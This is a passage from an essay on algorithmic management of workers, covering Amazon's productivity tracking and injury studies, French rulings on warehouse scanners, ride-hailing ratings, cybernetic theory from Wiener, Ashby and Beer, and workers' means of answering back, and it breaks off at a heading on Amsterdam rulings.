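In 2019 Colin Lecher of The Verge published the best-known documents on dismissal, papers from a labour dispute, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for "productivity"*. They showed that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers when the article appeared, so this was roughly one in eight. Amazon's lawyer wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, though the company said that supervisors could override it. Figures from one warehouse in 2017 and 2018 don't establish how often Amazon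 dismisses people now, but they make the company's phrase "very low" hard to accept without a number.

Amazon paused discipline for slow work when the pandemic began in March 2020. An internal team noticed that managers then wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety. Some of those cases may have been genuine, since the pandemic disrupted attendance, but the pattern suggests that managers can find other reasons to discipline people when the software no longer provides one.

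### Pace and injury

The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries per hour worked than the industry average in 2023. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those in other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own average 1,400. Comparing warehouses of similar size is sensible, but Amazon runs so many of the country's largest warehouses that its own injuries probably make up much of the average for that group.

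Neither comparison shows that pace causes the injuries. The committee's stronger evidence comes from Amazon's own research, Project Soteria, which began in 2020. *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (Insurance Journal, 2024) notes that the project's organisers described it as Amazon's first comprehensive analysis of what causes injuries in its warehouses. The team found a lower risk of injury with each of two temporary measures, the pause in discipline for slow work and an increase in time off, and asked Amazon to make both permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity". Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace for the jobs it had studied, but Amazon rejected that too.

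In 2021 a different group, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of a back injury rose. It also designed a way to keep pickers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it.

Amazon replies that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that it never used the study. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that did not work. The committee treats the short breaks and the limit on repetitions as different measures, so the failure of one is weak evidence about the other. Amazon's criticism of Soteria is stronger. The pause in discipline coincided with a pandemic that changed staffing, orders and the layout of the work, so a comparison of injuries before and after the pause could easily mistake the effects of those changes for the effect of the pause.

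Amazon also won in court. Washington state's safety regulator had cited the company for putting workers at risk, but after six weeks of testimony a judge threw out the citations, ruling that the regulator had not established that the pace was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. It seriously weakens the claim that the link is proven, though it does not show that the pace is safe.

Amazon's main argument is weaker. The company says that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as its deliveries got faster, but that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps from the journey. If so, deliveries can get faster without anyone packing faster, and the fall in injuries doesn't show whether faster packing causes them.

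If Soteria was right, the loop also has a timing problem. A screen can show a slow scan within seconds, but shoulder damage may take months to appear. An employer who relies on injuries to judge whether the rate is too high will find out only after many people have worked at that pace.

### The French decision on scanners

European law gave a French regulator a way to challenge the measurements themselves. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that it considered three scanner indicators illegal:

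| Indicator | What triggered it, according to the CNIL |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A gap in scanning of between one and ten minutes |
| "Idle time" | A gap in scanning of ten minutes or more |

The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even a very short pause. It also considered keeping every worker's detailed data and statistics for 31 days excessive. It accepted that the demands of Amazon's business could justify a scanner system, and said supervisors could coach or reassign workers using live data and, for example, weekly totals. The fine also covered faults in the company's video surveillance and failures to inform temporary workers about data collection.

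Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from an association of European administrative courts, the judges found that all three indicators were lawful because they went no further than the company's legitimate interests required. The judges agreed with the CNIL that keeping the indicators indiscriminately for 31 days was unlawful.

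PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the court held that the 1.25-second rule is used to identify likely handling errors, not to set the pace of work. That seems right, because even the highest stowing rate that American workers reported to the Senate leaves about ten seconds an item, so a gap of 1.25 seconds probably means that someone has scanned several things at once. PPC Land also reports that the court thought it proportionate to flag a gap only after ten minutes, and that it described the latency indicator as covering the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, which sounds much narrower than the CNIL's version.

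Under the ruling, Amazon can still measure and correct its French workers much as before, provided it can justify how long it keeps the results. A worker may still have to explain why her scanner was idle for 11 minutes. Even the CNIL's stricter decision would have let Amazon measure and correct workers, though in less detail.

### Ratings and dispatch

Ride-hailing companies manage people who have no fixed workplace and, in many countries, no employment contract. The research review *Algorithmic Management* traces the term in its title to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues.

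A driver's phone reports her location and whether she accepts the trips the app offers her, and passengers rate her from one to five stars. The company compares the results with minimum standards. In the mid-2010s, Uber could remove a driver from the app if her average rating fell below a local threshold, often about 4.6 stars. A driver can therefore lose her work through the ratings of passengers who never meet one another and may not know the threshold. Some may give four stars as a good mark without realising that it counts against her.

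Average ratings are harsh on new drivers because each rating counts for more. If nine passengers give a new driver five stars and the tenth, annoyed by the traffic, gives her one, her average drops to 4.6. A driver with 500 trips would need 50 one-star ratings to reach the same figure. In feedback terms, the gain is far higher for the newcomer, although she has had the least time to learn the job.

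Platforms also correct drivers through pay. When passengers in one district outnumber the available cars, the app may raise fares there to attract drivers. This correction applies to the whole fleet, but drivers can ignore it. It can overshoot because drivers need time to arrive. If forty drivers head for a district that is short of ten cars, most will arrive after the higher fare has ended, and the places they left may now have too few cars.

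People still do much of the managing. The review describes three levels of system. At the lowest, the system prompts human managers to step in; at the middle level, it runs without needing them; and at the highest, it does not let them intervene. Most workplaces are at the lowest level, including warehouses, where software prompts managers to encourage and discipline workers. Ride-hailing is a rare example of the middle level. Food delivery companies use supervisors and team leaders as well as apps, as did the courier company where Schaupp worked.

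Researchers at Stanford and MIT drew on more than 1,100 articles to identify six ways that software controls workers. Their widely used list, summarised in Social Europe's *Algorithmic control* (2021), applies equally well to drivers and packers. The software directs workers by restricting and recommending, evaluates them by recording and rating, and disciplines them by replacing and rewarding.

### How common it is, and whether it works

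Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan. Managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried about unclear responsibility, tools whose reasoning they could not follow, and workers' health.

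These figures are an upper limit on how common cybernetic labour management is, because using a single tool is enough to be counted, even if that tool doesn't complete a feedback loop. A separate survey of Spain and Germany, cited in *Algorithmic Management*, found that scheduling was the most common use.

Monitoring on its own does not seem to make people work better. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples of workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but stress was higher with every kind of monitoring they compared. Workers had better attitudes towards their jobs when employers were open about monitoring and made it less invasive. In another meta-analysis from the same year, Siegel, König and Lazar found that monitoring had a correlation of almost exactly zero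 with performance and 0.11 with stress. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between workers.

These averages do not show what happens at Amazon. Many of the studies examine what changes when an employer starts monitoring people, and few involve a rule under which the lowest-ranked workers can lose their jobs. Such a rule might well raise output and might also cause far more stress than typical monitoring. An internal Amazon report from October 2020 linked discipline for speed and quality to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated".

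In a much-cited 1996 review, Kluger and DeNisi found that telling people how they had done improved their performance on average but worsened it in more than a third of cases. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. Telling a packer that she ranks 58th of 60, for example, is more likely to distract her from her work than telling her that a box needs more tape.

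The effect of technology on work also depends on workers' bargaining power. *Algorithmic Management* describes research by Krzywdzinski, Evers and Gerber on wearable devices that guide people through tasks. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little power, the devices led to more standardised tasks, fewer decisions for workers and smaller staffs. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the same standardisation made their work less intense. The study covers only short-term effects, but it shows that an employer can use a more efficient method to make a job easier instead of demanding more work.

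### Digital Taylorism or something else

Many writers call these practices "digital Taylorism". Taylor would have recognised the packer's card, with its seconds for each step. Rani and Williams also trace much of the software back to him, but add that car factories and call centres developed this kind of surveillance between his time and now. They say the main novelty is how much data companies can now collect about each worker.

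Schaupp (2020), in *Taylorismus oder Kybernetik*, thinks "digital Taylorism" correctly describes how employers divide and simplify work and, to some extent, how they know more than workers do. But he thinks the term leaves out feedback, self-organisation, the automation of middle management and the insecurity of digital jobs, all of which he traces to cybernetics. He argues that constant feedback had long been central to cybernetics and that digital sensors have now made it technically feasible in the control of labour.

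The Amazon evidence mostly supports Schaupp. Taylor's instruction cards set a standard in advance, whereas Amazon's expected rates change with what a site's workers achieve. Workers who watch their rate and speed up without being told to are organising themselves, if only in the narrow sense of adjusting their pace to meet a target. Schaupp's point about middle management fits less well, because Amazon still sends junior managers to talk to slow workers on every shift, although it has automated much of the decision about whom they should talk to.

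Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, reject the Taylorist comparison for another reason. They think scientific management treated people as programmable machines, while algorithmic management treats machines as capable of learning. They also object to studying algorithmic management only as a way of supervising labour. When someone buys a product through a social media app, the same click can order a component from a supplier, record the buyer's tastes for advertisers and show the purchase to her friends. Stark and Vanden Broeck say that platforms "co-opt" people like her, meaning that they use the activity of people outside the firm without employing or negotiating with them.

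This helps explain Uber in a way that Taylor's theory cannot, because passengers who rate drivers do part of a supervisor's job, unpaid and often without knowing it. Stark and Vanden Broeck conclude that such ratings are not a supervisory hierarchy, however unequal the power behind them. That is true of the passengers, who answer to nobody for their ratings, but less convincing about the company, which sets the rating threshold and can remove drivers from the app. The conclusion hardly describes an Amazon warehouse, where packers and their managers all have targets to meet and the managers report to managers of their own.

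Schaupp's account therefore better explains how employers control the pace of work, and Stark and Vanden Broeck's better explains how platforms get customers to help. Taylor remains useful on the design of the jobs. He claimed that his experts had studied the work and could defend the standard they set. When an employer instead calculates this week's expected rate from the team's recent performance, the rate can rise without anyone having judged that it should.

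## Whether workers can answer back and change the goal

When an employer calculates the expected rate from a team's output, every scan a packer makes affects the target, but she has no say in it. She cannot use a scan to report that she thinks the rate is unsafe. "Feedback" can mean either data that an employer takes from workers to correct them or messages from workers that can change the target or the system. Wiener wanted messages in organisations to travel up as well as down and to affect what managers decide, but his main example concerns equipment that only confirms its orders.

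### The Panama Canal control room

Operators in the control rooms of the Panama Canal locks send orders to the towing locomotives, sluices and gates. Indicators called telltales show whether the equipment has received each order and carried it out. Wiener wrote that without them, a lock master might assume that a locomotive had stopped when it had not, and send a battleship into the gates.

Wiener thought the same principle applied to states, armies and individuals. He blamed the British defeat at Saratoga in 1777 on a careless failure to send orders from England for two armies to meet. He concluded that the administrators of a government, university or corporation should take part in two-way communication, or they may base their policy on "a complete misconception of the facts that their underlings possess".

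A warehouse scanner is an excellent telltale because it confirms within a second that a worker has received an order and carried it out. By the standard of the canal locks, Amazon's warehouses therefore have better two-way communication than almost any workplace of 1950. But a telltale can report only what its designer provided for. A packer might stop for 40 seconds because a label is torn, a new colleague needs help or the box is too heavy to lift alone. The scanner records the same 40 seconds in each case but not the reason, which only the worker knows.

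Letting workers type in their reasons would not be enough either, because a manager could read them all and keep the rate as it was. Wiener argues from Saratoga that officials need accurate information, and a well-informed tyrant would have that. He seems to want more in 1950, when he complains about organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, since people are supposed to act on an order. He also seems to want more when he remarks that applause gives a performer some two-way communication. An audience judges the show by its own standards, and a comedian who hears only silence has good reason to change the act.

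### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An employer who cares only about output may still need workers' judgment. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby found that any controller is limited by the range of responses it has. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he presented this limit as a game. One player stands for disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and the regulator wants the same letter every time.

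Suppose that no letter appears twice in any column. To get the same letter again after the row changes, the regulator then has to move to a new column. With three columns she can do this for three rows at most. On the fourth, she has to reuse a column and accept a different letter. If there are nine rows, she will end up with at least three different outcomes:

fewest possible outcomes = number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

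This is the **law of requisite variety**. As an invented example from a factory, a worker fits covers onto housings, and the gap between them can be any whole number of millimetres from 0 to 7. She may fill it with one spacer, or leave it alone:

| Spacers she may use | Gaps left over | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 7 mm | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 |
| None or 4 mm | 0 to 3 mm | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
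| None, 2, 4 or 6 mm | 0 or 1 mm | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| None, or any size from 1 to 7 mm | 0 mm | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |

She needs eight responses for eight disturbances to make every cover fit perfectly. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and four responses are 2 bits, so at least 1 bit of variety, or two different gaps, remains in the third row of the table.

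The regulator also needs information. Ashby showed that its capacity to carry messages limits how well it can regulate. Suppose that a planner in an office chooses the spacers, and the worker can report only whether a gap is small (0 to 3 mm) or large (4 to 7 mm). Even with all eight options in stock, the planner can choose only one for each report, so the remaining gap could still be any of at least four sizes. The worker can see the gap and would leave none with the same spacers.

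The law is weaker when one response can deal with many disturbances, and Ashby allowed for this in an extended version. Foam packing protects a vase from bumps on any side. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that copes with a complex environment only by moving at random more often or less often. An employer can also remove the disturbances, for example by buying housings that are all the same size. The Gilbreths' sorted bricks had the same effect.

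Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to human institutions arguably "more art than science". That seems fair, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a warehouse the way one can list eight gaps. The law still explains why a fixed instruction card works badly when the work varies. But it takes the target as given, so it can show that a worker needs more ways of closing the gap while she still has no say in whether to close it.

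### Beer's argument for local autonomy

Stafford Beer, a British manager in the steel industry, used Ashby's law to argue about who should make decisions. According to Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), a friend gave Beer a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, and Beer wrote to Wiener about applying it to steelmaking. Wiener invited him to MIT and later called him the father of management cybernetics, the application of cybernetics to organisations.

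Beer's **Viable System Model** has five levels, which he based on the human nervous system and thought were common to all stable organisations:

1. Units that do the work, each with its own management.
2. Coordination between the units, such as a shared timetable.
3. Day-to-day management of the units as a whole, including the division of resources.
4. Planning, which looks outwards and ahead.
5. Policy, which settles what the whole organisation is for.

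Each working unit contains the same five levels on a smaller scale. A steel company might contain a rolling mill, which contains a team of rollers.

Suppose a company has ten workshops and each faces one of eight possible problems every morning. Together they can be in 8^10 different situations, or more than a billion. A head office that gave all the orders would have to tell these apart and respond to each, while a local manager needs only eight responses. Beer therefore wanted units to deal with most disturbances themselves, and higher levels to step in only when the stability of the whole required it. Anagora's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* quotes Medina describing Beer's aim as stability for the entire firm "without sacrificing the autonomy of its component parts".

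Cheap computers have weakened this argument. Head office can identify which of a billion situations it faces from ten reports of three bits each, and any phone could process them. Autonomy granted because head office can't process enough information shrinks as head office becomes able to process more. Beer's case is now strongest for problems that nobody put on the list. Three bits can distinguish only eight problems, so if a ninth turns up in one workshop, head office will receive a report of one of the other eight.

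The model also gives teams autonomy mainly over how they pursue goals. A team may solve its own problems, but the fifth level decides the purposes it works towards, so the team's ability to change the goal depends on who belongs to that level.

### Workers in Project Cybersyn

Fernando Flores, a young engineer at Chile's state development agency, wrote to Beer in July 1971, and on 12 November Beer presented his model to Salvador Allende, the country's elected socialist president. Medina tells the story mainly from Beer's recollections. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, quickly understood the comparison with the nervous system. He insisted that the system be decentralised, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation. When Beer reached the fifth and top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, the people".

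The story does not explain how the people would exercise this power. Medina notes that Allende generally equated political leadership with the popular will. But a textile worker who disagreed with her factory's production target could not have changed it just because the president believed he spoke for her.

The plan, later named Project Cybersyn, was to connect every nationalised firm to a computer in Santiago so that the government could respond to problems quickly. It had four parts: a telex network, software that looked for unusual changes in production figures, an economic simulator and an operations room. To protect local autonomy, the software gave a factory whose figures went outside their normal range a limited time to correct the problem before it alerted the next level up. An Amazon packer whose idle time appears on her manager's screen during the same shift has no such chance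 to fix a problem before her manager sees it.

Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories because they knew the production process best. In practice, the engineers dealt mostly with managers, and many workers knew little about the project. The P2P Foundation records that the team sometimes won over factory managers by promising to install a telex machine for free. The designers also seem to have pictured "the worker" as a man in a factory, which left out peasants and miners.

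Beer also proposed a dial that people at home could use to show how satisfied they were with what a politician was saying on television. The government never introduced it. Like applause, the dial would have shown politicians whether people were unhappy, but not why or what to do instead.

A much harsher review in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2015), accuses the project of paying lip service to participation. It calls the promise of freedom a trick that lets people do as they like only if the state can easily neutralise the results. The criticism of the project's intentions goes too far, because Allende's government did try to bring workers into the management of nationalised firms by other means. But the review correctly identifies a weakness in Beer's idea of autonomy, which is that a unit may do as it likes only until it disturbs the whole, and somebody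 else decides when that has happened.

The telex network proved most useful during a strike by truck owners in October 1972, when the government used it to find out where supplies were short and redirect the trucks it still had. This shows that factories and officials could communicate quickly in an emergency, but it shows little about whether workers could influence a plan. Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, says that the system was never fully implemented. A military coup overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and ended the work. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, acknowledges that nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term. Chile is therefore good evidence that including workers takes more than a president's instruction, but it provides very little evidence of what would have happened if the engineers had followed that instruction.

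### Controlled self-organisation

Managers in private companies have also taken up the language of self-organisation. Raffetseder, Schaupp and Staab (2017), in *Kybernetik und Kontrolle*, studied Salesforce, a widely used sales management program, and sensor systems for factories in Germany. They interviewed managers who used these systems and engineers who developed them.

Salesforce records what sales staff do in the program and shows them their progress against targets, in red if they are far below target and green if they have met it. It also ranks them by the sales they have closed that month. The targets may be set by managers or may be the software's default values, which people at the company may not have chosen. The program can also give each new task to whoever has the fewest waiting, so an employee who finishes her tasks quickly gets more work even if no supervisor notices.

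The factory systems included a glove with sensors in the fingers and a small computer on the back of the hand, which immediately alerted the wearer to a mistake. Its developer promised managers a better overview and workers the chance to organise themselves. One manager described a system that could show whether a worker took half an hour over a five-minute walk from the door, how often he went to the toilet and how he held his soldering iron. The manager said he was shocked by how much he could see, and wanted to give the data to the worker instead, along with the fastest colleague's times, so that the worker could "tune" himself.

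Raffetseder and colleagues call this controlled self-regulation. Workers get some freedom to organise the job, provided they use it to pursue the company's goals, while management keeps almost exclusive access to the full data. The manager said that workers could also report faults and suggest improvements, immediately and digitally. This gives workers more say than a scanner does, because a suggestion could in principle change the system. But he introduced the offer by saying that the company wanted something from its workers and set requirements for them, and he did not say that they could suggest different requirements. A works councillor at a car company, who represented employees, described the spread of sensors as "total control".

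Sales staff did find a way to answer back, but a poor one. Salesforce can block them from continuing until they have filled in every compulsory field about a customer conversation, sometimes by choosing from a fixed list. When the rules were too strict, many typed meaningless characters to get past them. This is Ashby's problem again, because customers say far more kinds of things than the form can record. Managers who tighten the form to get better data may get worse data, and with it the misconception of the facts that Wiener warned about.

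In *Rekursivität und Horizontalisierung*, Schaupp and Staab (2018) describe a large German online retailer that required office staff to give each other feedback. Every quarter, each employee had to rate 15 colleagues and obtain at least 15 ratings. The ratings were mostly anonymous and used a questionnaire that reflected the company's philosophy. Staff who asked what would happen to the data got no answer. Workers could send messages that corrected their colleagues, but they could not use them to question the standard.

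The industrial part of that article draws on interviews with six managers and seven engineers, which, according to the article, support only cautious generalisations. People who sell or install such systems are reliable sources on what they hope the systems will do, but less reliable on what happens afterwards. The strikes and slowdowns in Schaupp's own study of German companies suggest that many workers do not adjust their behaviour as intended.

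### Behind the curtain

Workers may also refuse to share what they know. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China, then the second largest mobile phone plant in the world. Managers could see across floors the length of several football pitches, and computers tracked output in real time. Three Chinese-born students worked on the assembly lines for a month without telling their workmates they were researchers.

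Their workmates taught them quicker ways to do the job, and told them not to use these when a manager came near. One student estimated that operators could apply bar-code stickers at least four times as fast as with the official method. They hid such tricks even though they earned a flat rate for each shift. One former operator explained that managers wanted data showing that an idea was valuable, and workers had no such data. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. The whiteboard at the front of one line showed the hourly target met exactly every time, because the man filling it in wrote 240 without looking at the computer. Telltales on the lock gates of the Panama Canal are reliable partly because their signals, unlike workers' reports, are not affected by worry about a manager's reaction.

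One of the operators had remarked that her line could be much more productive with curtains all round it, so Bernstein then tested her idea in an experiment. He chose two of about 16 similar lines at random and curtained them off for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, which gave him four crews behind curtains and 28 for comparison. Managers could still enter, and the computers continued to track output.

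| Crews | Before (good units an hour) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The difference between the two changes is 24.9 units an hour, or about 11.5 per cent of the curtained crews' earlier output. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to between 14.5 and 16.7 units, or roughly 7 to 8 per cent. The night crews improved at least as much even though they believed the curtains were there for the day shift, which suggests that the crews were not working harder merely because they knew someone was studying them.

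Behind the curtains, operators moved between stations to clear bottlenecks and learned one another's jobs. They copied down English error messages they could not read, and a line supporter, who assisted the operators, got a manager to translate them. The operators could then fix some faults without waiting for an engineer. In Ashby's terms, they had more responses available. They also asked for a large screen inside the curtain that showed their real progress towards the target, so they did not object to measurement when they could use it themselves.

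Two lines in one factory are a small sample, and the result may not hold where workers would use privacy to rest. Still, it counts against the idea that more information flowing upwards always makes an organisation work better. The curtain reduced what managers could see, but it may eventually have helped workers communicate with them. Analysts noticed the higher output after about a month, and people then came to find out what the crews were doing differently. By then the operators could provide data when asked for it.

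The curtain did not let anyone change the quota. Managers set quotas partly by assuming that lines would get faster with experience, so they could have taken the operators' improvements as a reason to expect more from them.

*Having a voice in your group* reports on a larger experiment that gave workers some influence over their goals, involving 1,752 workers in 65 groups in Chinese factories. Half the groups, chosen at random, held a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks in which the supervisor stepped aside while workers discussed ideas and set personal goals. In the other groups, the supervisor continued to speak and set the goals while a researcher watched. The meetings raised individual productivity by an average of 10.6 per cent, and the gain lasted for nine weeks after the experiment ended.

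The two experiments are good evidence that employers can lose output by insisting on one-way control, but weaker evidence that employers will give it up. A personal goal is also different from a company's minimum. Both experiments depended on managers who agreed to them and could end them at any time.

### Works councils and union agreements

German law gives some workers a say that their employer cannot simply withdraw. Employees may elect a works council, which represents them within the company and is legally separate from a trade union. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can make a binding decision. Since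 2021, councils have also had a stronger right to call in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess an AI system.

A warehouse's works council could, for example, accept scanners for tracking stock but insist that nobody use the data to discipline slow workers. The employer would still have a target and a measurement but would lose one means of correction. The council has less power over the target itself. The rule on monitoring does not let it decide how many parcels an hour the employer may expect, though it has a separate right to a say in piece rates and similar pay linked to results. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a council, though larger workplaces are more likely to have one.

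*Between control and participation*, a case study of a logistics company, divides the making of a management system into setting goals, producing data and analysing the data. It examines how managers, engineers, data scientists and workers negotiated over these phases. The managers were not aiming at surveillance, but the system still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power. A council that checked only for spying could easily miss this. Workers who want to influence such a system need to be involved when the company sets the goals, because by the time it asks them for data it has already decided what to look for.

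Evidence on codetermination, workers' legal share in company decisions, is mildly encouraging at best. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed studies from several countries and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. These findings make it hard to believe either that codetermination ruins companies or that a formal say in decisions is enough to change how companies treat people.

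In the United States, unions have to win such rights by contract. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified an agreement that runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and protects jobs where employers bring in partly automated equipment. This is close to the second course that Wiener offered Reuther, suppressing the machines, except that the dockworkers are trying to keep them out of their own ports and need not keep the ideas secret. The agreement gives dockworkers real power over whether a machine replaces them, but not necessarily over how closely software may supervise those who remain.

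Journalists at Politico had a contract that required 60 days' notice of certain new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken it by publishing AI-generated summaries of live political events and offering subscribers a tool that produced reports. The ruling shows that such a clause can be enforced. But some of the summaries had appeared in the summer of 2024, so the journalists waited more than a year for a decision, whereas warehouse software can correct a packer within seconds. Statutory rights to an explanation or a review may help someone contest a particular decision, but they too apply only after the system has acted.

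The United Automobile Workers' contracts with the big American carmakers may offer a better model for the packer's problem. They have long allowed strikes over production standards while the contract is in force, so workers can challenge a faster line without waiting years for the next round of bargaining. The model would need adapting for a warehouse, because an expected rate that rises by half a parcel a week never produces one obvious speed-up to strike over. A union could fix a starting rate in the contract and treat any increase above it, however gradual, as a change that the employer has to negotiate.

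## Who is responsible when a system decides about a worker

A union can bargain over next month's rate, but a worker who has already been warned or lost her account needs somebody to answer for that decision. Her manager may reply that the system made it. Wiener thought nobody could escape responsibility this way. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that whoever throws responsibility on a machine casts it "to the winds" and finds it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

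Wiener treated relying on a machine as a choice. An employer who lets software dismiss the slowest packers has decided that some people will lose their jobs, even if he never learns their names. He could have examined the rule first, limited what the software could do, or kept the decision for himself. Wiener applied this view both to machines that follow fixed instructions and to machines that learn. He expected the two kinds to go wrong in different ways, and illustrated each danger with a story.

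### The Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

The first story is "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener had already used in "The Machine Age" and retells in full in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*. A dried paw from India grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200, then his son dies and the son's employer offers him that sum without recognising any responsibility. The parents wish their son back, hear a knocking at the door that night, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

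In "The Monkey's Paw", a story Wiener used to warn about automation, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The paw grants exactly what he asked for, and he forgot to add that he didn't want the money if his son had to die for it. Wiener thought a machine that cannot learn would be just as literal. A manager who wants to stop people loafing may ask for a report of every long gap between scans. The software will also report the woman who stopped to help an injured colleague, because nobody programmed it to leave her out.

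The second story comes from the *One Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a djinnee, who says he will kill him. Early in his captivity the djinnee had meant to reward whoever freed him, but over the centuries he changed his mind. Wiener used the djinnee to stand for a machine that learns, which may make decisions its owners would not have made or accepted.

Suppose a delivery platform trains a fraud detector on accounts that its staff have closed. The detector might learn to flag couriers who turn down many short trips, although nobody wrote such a rule. The platform would have to keep checking what the detector did, because reading the instructions in advance would not reveal the problem.

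Wiener suggested one partial protection. A chess machine that learns can have the rules of chess built in as constraints, so that it can change its tactics but never make an illegal move. Similarly, a platform could prevent its software from closing an account, whatever the software had learned. But a constraint works only against a danger that somebody has foreseen, as Wiener said of the "failsafe" devices fashionable in the 1960s.

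### Know-what and the corporation

Wiener blamed these dangers on a shortage of know-what, the judgment about which purposes to pursue. His example was a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two, it was clear that he was fascinated by the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. He had plenty of know-how, the skill to achieve a purpose, but little idea of what the piano was for.

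Ranking packers by speed takes know-how, and better data can make the ranking more accurate. But no improvement in the ranking will settle whether the slowest five per cent deserve a warning, because that is a matter of know-what.

Wiener extended the warning to organisations. He wrote that a Monkey's Paw "of skin and bone" is as deadly as one made of steel, and that a whole corporation can be as fearsome as the djinnee. A clerk who has to close every account with a fraud score above 90 is part of such a machine. For Wiener, then, putting a person into the procedure could not be enough unless she were free to use her judgment.

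Large organisations also make it easy to lose track of who decided. The supplier of a warehouse system can say that it only sold the software, the analyst that he only calculated the ranking, and the supervisor that she only delivered the warning, and all three may be telling the truth. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener suspected that people sometimes want this result. He compared it with giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, and said that a machine was attractive because of its "presumed objectivity". He admitted that the motive is hard to prove in any given case. Most employers probably buy such software because it is cheap, not to avoid the packer's questions, but that leaves her no better off.

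### Machines faster than their critics

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) added the problem of speed. After 10 to 20 hours of play, draughts programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener argued that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but only long after it had acted, when their criticism could no longer prevent harm.

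Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the machine off at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can no longer feel where his limbs are, so he cannot stand.

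Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI researchers, notably Stuart Russell, have quoted this sentence as an early statement of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

Automated discipline has the same mismatch of speeds. An app can suspend a driver in a moment, but a regulator took until August 2026 to fine Uber for automated suspensions that French drivers had complained about in 2020.

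We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it may be unfair to blame anybody for the result, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

Matthias has a point about blame, but responsibility also includes explaining what happened, stopping it and making up for it. If a dog that has never bitten anyone bites the postman, its owner may deserve little blame, but she should still pay for the damage and keep the dog indoors. Similarly, an employer who saves money by using a system can reasonably pay for the harm its mistakes cause. Few cases of automated discipline are as hard to explain as Matthias's argument requires. For example, when software removes a driver for an average rating below 4.6, a person chose that threshold.

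### The Amsterdam rulings

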